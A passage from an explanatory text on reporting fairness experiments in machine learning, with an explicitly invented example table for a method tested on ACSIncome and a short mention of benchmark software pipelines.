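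Here is how the main entries might look for an invented method tested on ACSIncome.

| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Data and label | 2018, all states, 1,664,500 rows, none deleted; thresholds of $50,000 and $30,000 |
| Groups | Four racial groups, the smallest with 9,000 people in the test set |
| Use of the protected attribute | During training only |
| Tuning | 50 settings for every method and for the unconstrained model, chosen on validation data |
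| Accuracy with no constraint | 80.0%, with a demographic parity gap of 15 points |
| Accuracy at gaps of 10, 5 and 2 points | 79.6%, 79.1% and 78.4% |
| Group thresholds at the same gaps | 79.7%, 79.2% and 78.4% |
| Cost at 5 points, with its margin | 0.9 ± 0.07 points on one test set; 0.8 to 1.0 over five splits |
| Effect on other measures | Equal opportunity gap up from 8 to 12 points |

In this table, the new method appears to be no more accurate than simple thresholds. It might still be worth using because it doesn't require anyone's race at decision time, which readers can see only because the table includes the third row.

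Software now handles much of the routine work. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) offers a standard pipeline for methods that change the data before training, and Simson and colleagues provide one that downloads, prepares and splits all 44 of their datasets. For researchers who can't run 136 scenarios, they also chose a set of five on which fairness methods behave as differently as possible, and three sets in which no two datasets come from the same country.
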